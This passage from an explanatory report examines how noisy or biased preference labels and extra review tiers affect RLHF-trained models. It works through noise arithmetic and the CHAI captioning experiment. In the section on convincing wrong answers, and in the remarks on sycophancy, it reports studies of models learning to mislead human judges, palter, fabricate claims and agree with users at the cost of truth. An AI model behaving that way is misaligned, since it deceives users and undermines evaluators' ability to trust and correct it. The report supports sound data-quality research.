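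A label can also be correct under the rater's instructions but wrong for the customer's purpose. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small AI model, classified 82.2 per cent of the preferred answers as unsafe in 43,452 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The raters had been asked to mark the safer of two answers, and both were often bad, so a rater could prefer an unsafe answer without making a mistake. The researchers wanted pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and kept only 16 per cent. An auditor who checked the labels against the raters' instructions would have approved most of the pairs that the researchers discarded.

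### Random and consistent errors in training

How much the remaining errors matter depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose careful people prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, padded one in 80 of 100 comparisons. If 20 per cent of the labels flip at random, the short answer loses 16 of its 80 wins and gains 4 of the other answer's 20, so it now wins 68. In general, if a share s of labels flips, a true preference p becomes

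p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Flipped labels weaken a preference but don't reverse it unless more than half are flipped. Many reward models express a preference as a gap between two scores, where a gap of d means that the better answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If the better answer wins 80 per cent of comparisons, flipping 20 per cent of the labels lowers that to 68 per cent and shrinks the gap from 1.39 to 0.75. The developer can partly make up for this with more data. Showing that the better answer wins more than half the time takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at 68 per cent as at 80 per cent.

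Now suppose the wrong labels come from reviewers who like long answers, so that every change favours the long one.

| Labels changed, out of 100 | Short answer's wins if the changes are random | Short answer's wins if all changes favour the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 68 | 60 |
| 40 | 56 | 40 |

With 40 changed labels, random errors still leave a weak preference for the better answer, but a consistent bias toward longer answers teaches the model to pad its answers. More data with the same bias would only make the reward model more certain of the wrong preference.

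An audit that reports only "20 per cent wrong" cannot distinguish these cases, so auditors should also record which answer each wrong label favoured. Even a small sample helps. If wrong labels were equally likely to favour either kind of answer, ten of them would split nine to one or more unevenly only about 2 per cent of the time.

Some of the random noise comes from raters being inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each person's scores on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more in over half of these pairs. Not all of this is error, since similar prompts can deserve different scores, but a reviewer who overturns such a rating may well be replacing one passing impression with another.

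Consistent biases are also well documented. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two that reviewers can easily share, a preference for longer answers and one for fluent wrong answers. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against models of those preferences sometimes produced answers that agreed with the user at the expense of truth.

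Song and colleagues measured the damage from contradictory labels more directly. They trained a model on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimization and tracked how it ranked the pairs that the arbitrator had faulted. The model's ranking matched the label on 71 per cent of clean pairs but only 41 per cent of faulty ones, so it mostly learned the general pattern despite the faulty labels. Retraining from scratch after repairing or removing flagged records raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent overall, but by 3.1 to 3.5 per cent on test pairs whose labels they had corrected.

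That is a small gain from finding the errors, which is expected when a few per cent of labels contradict the rest. The method would do little against a bias that all the raters shared, because biased labels match their neighbours.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

If reviewers approve whatever persuades them, training on their approval may make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people whether the results were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the stories and 18.3 per cent for the programs, while the models got no better at either task. The judges had only about three to ten minutes per answer, much like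 a reviewer with a quota.

The latest follow-up weakens this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true. The model being trained often could not have found the right answer.

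Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened stories, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Shortening the stories therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but not all of the original result.

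They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on human approval gives models some incentive to mislead. The original researchers defended the missing story as realistic, since people with little time cannot read long sources either. That describes a reviewer with five minutes and no access to the writer's source reasonably well, though it describes careful feedback work poorly. Together, the two results suggest that a vendor can remove much of the risk by giving reviewers the evidence and enough time to read it.

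Other experiments are consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80 per cent. On a test about products for sale, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions the increases were smaller, at about 4 to 10 per cent.

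*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which models earned a reward only for changing a receiver's beliefs. On one set of test cases with a stubborn receiver, a model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Ordinary raters try to judge accuracy, so their feedback should do less harm. But a reviewer who approves whatever sounds right rewards the model in much the same way.

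### Training with and without a second check

Few projects have measured how an extra tier of review affects the trained model. Cen and colleagues did so for CHAI, the video-captioning project that paid reviewers according to how many errors they found. They compared a model trained on the writers' critiques before review with one trained on the critiques after review. They also deliberately damaged the reviewed critiques in three ways.

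| Critiques used in training | Captions | Reward | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the reviewers' check | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Before the reviewers' check | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Checked, then stripped of the suggested fixes | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Checked, then with a correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Checked, then with a wrong point put in | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |

The reward column shows how often the reward model scored a corrected caption above the faulty draft, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The other two columns are BLEU-4 scores, which measure how many short runs of words a model's text shares with a reference text. The reviewers' check cut the reward model's mistakes from 26.9 to 10.2 per cent of pairs and raised the two BLEU-4 scores by about a quarter and a sixth, respectively.

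The comparison was meant to change only the critiques. The scores for checked critiques are the same as those of the project's main model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, and Cen and colleagues give one group of settings for this kind of training, including three passes through the data. This implies that every row used the same starting model and settings, but Cen and colleagues do not confirm this for each row or say whether the unchecked set covered the same videos and had the same number of examples. They also give one score per row with no margin of error, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between repeated training runs of the same model.

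The test may favour the checked data. The reference captions and critiques came from the same project, so a model trained on reviewed text would match them better partly because it had picked up the reviewers' wording and habits. If the reviewers shared a mistaken idea about camera angles, a model that learned it would score higher. The size of the gain is also a little surprising, because Cen and colleagues report that 95 per cent of captions were accurate after one round of critique and revision. Either the reviewers improved many critiques whose captions were already acceptable, or something besides the corrected errors contributed.

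In the deliberately damaged critiques, adding a wrong point did more harm than leaving out a right one on all three measures, and it made the reward model perform slightly worse than guessing. The researchers damaged critiques throughout the data, far more often than a real reviewer would, so the scores don't predict the effect of a 3 per cent false-correction rate. But they suggest that a vendor should count a reviewer's false correction as at least as harmful as a missed error.

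A developer could run a fairer version of the test on its own data. It would save each item as it was before and after review, then train the same model several times on each version. People outside the pipeline would write the reference answers and judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If the model trained on reviewed data did better only when the vendor's own reviewers wrote the reference answers, the extra tier would mostly be training the model to match the reviewers' taste.
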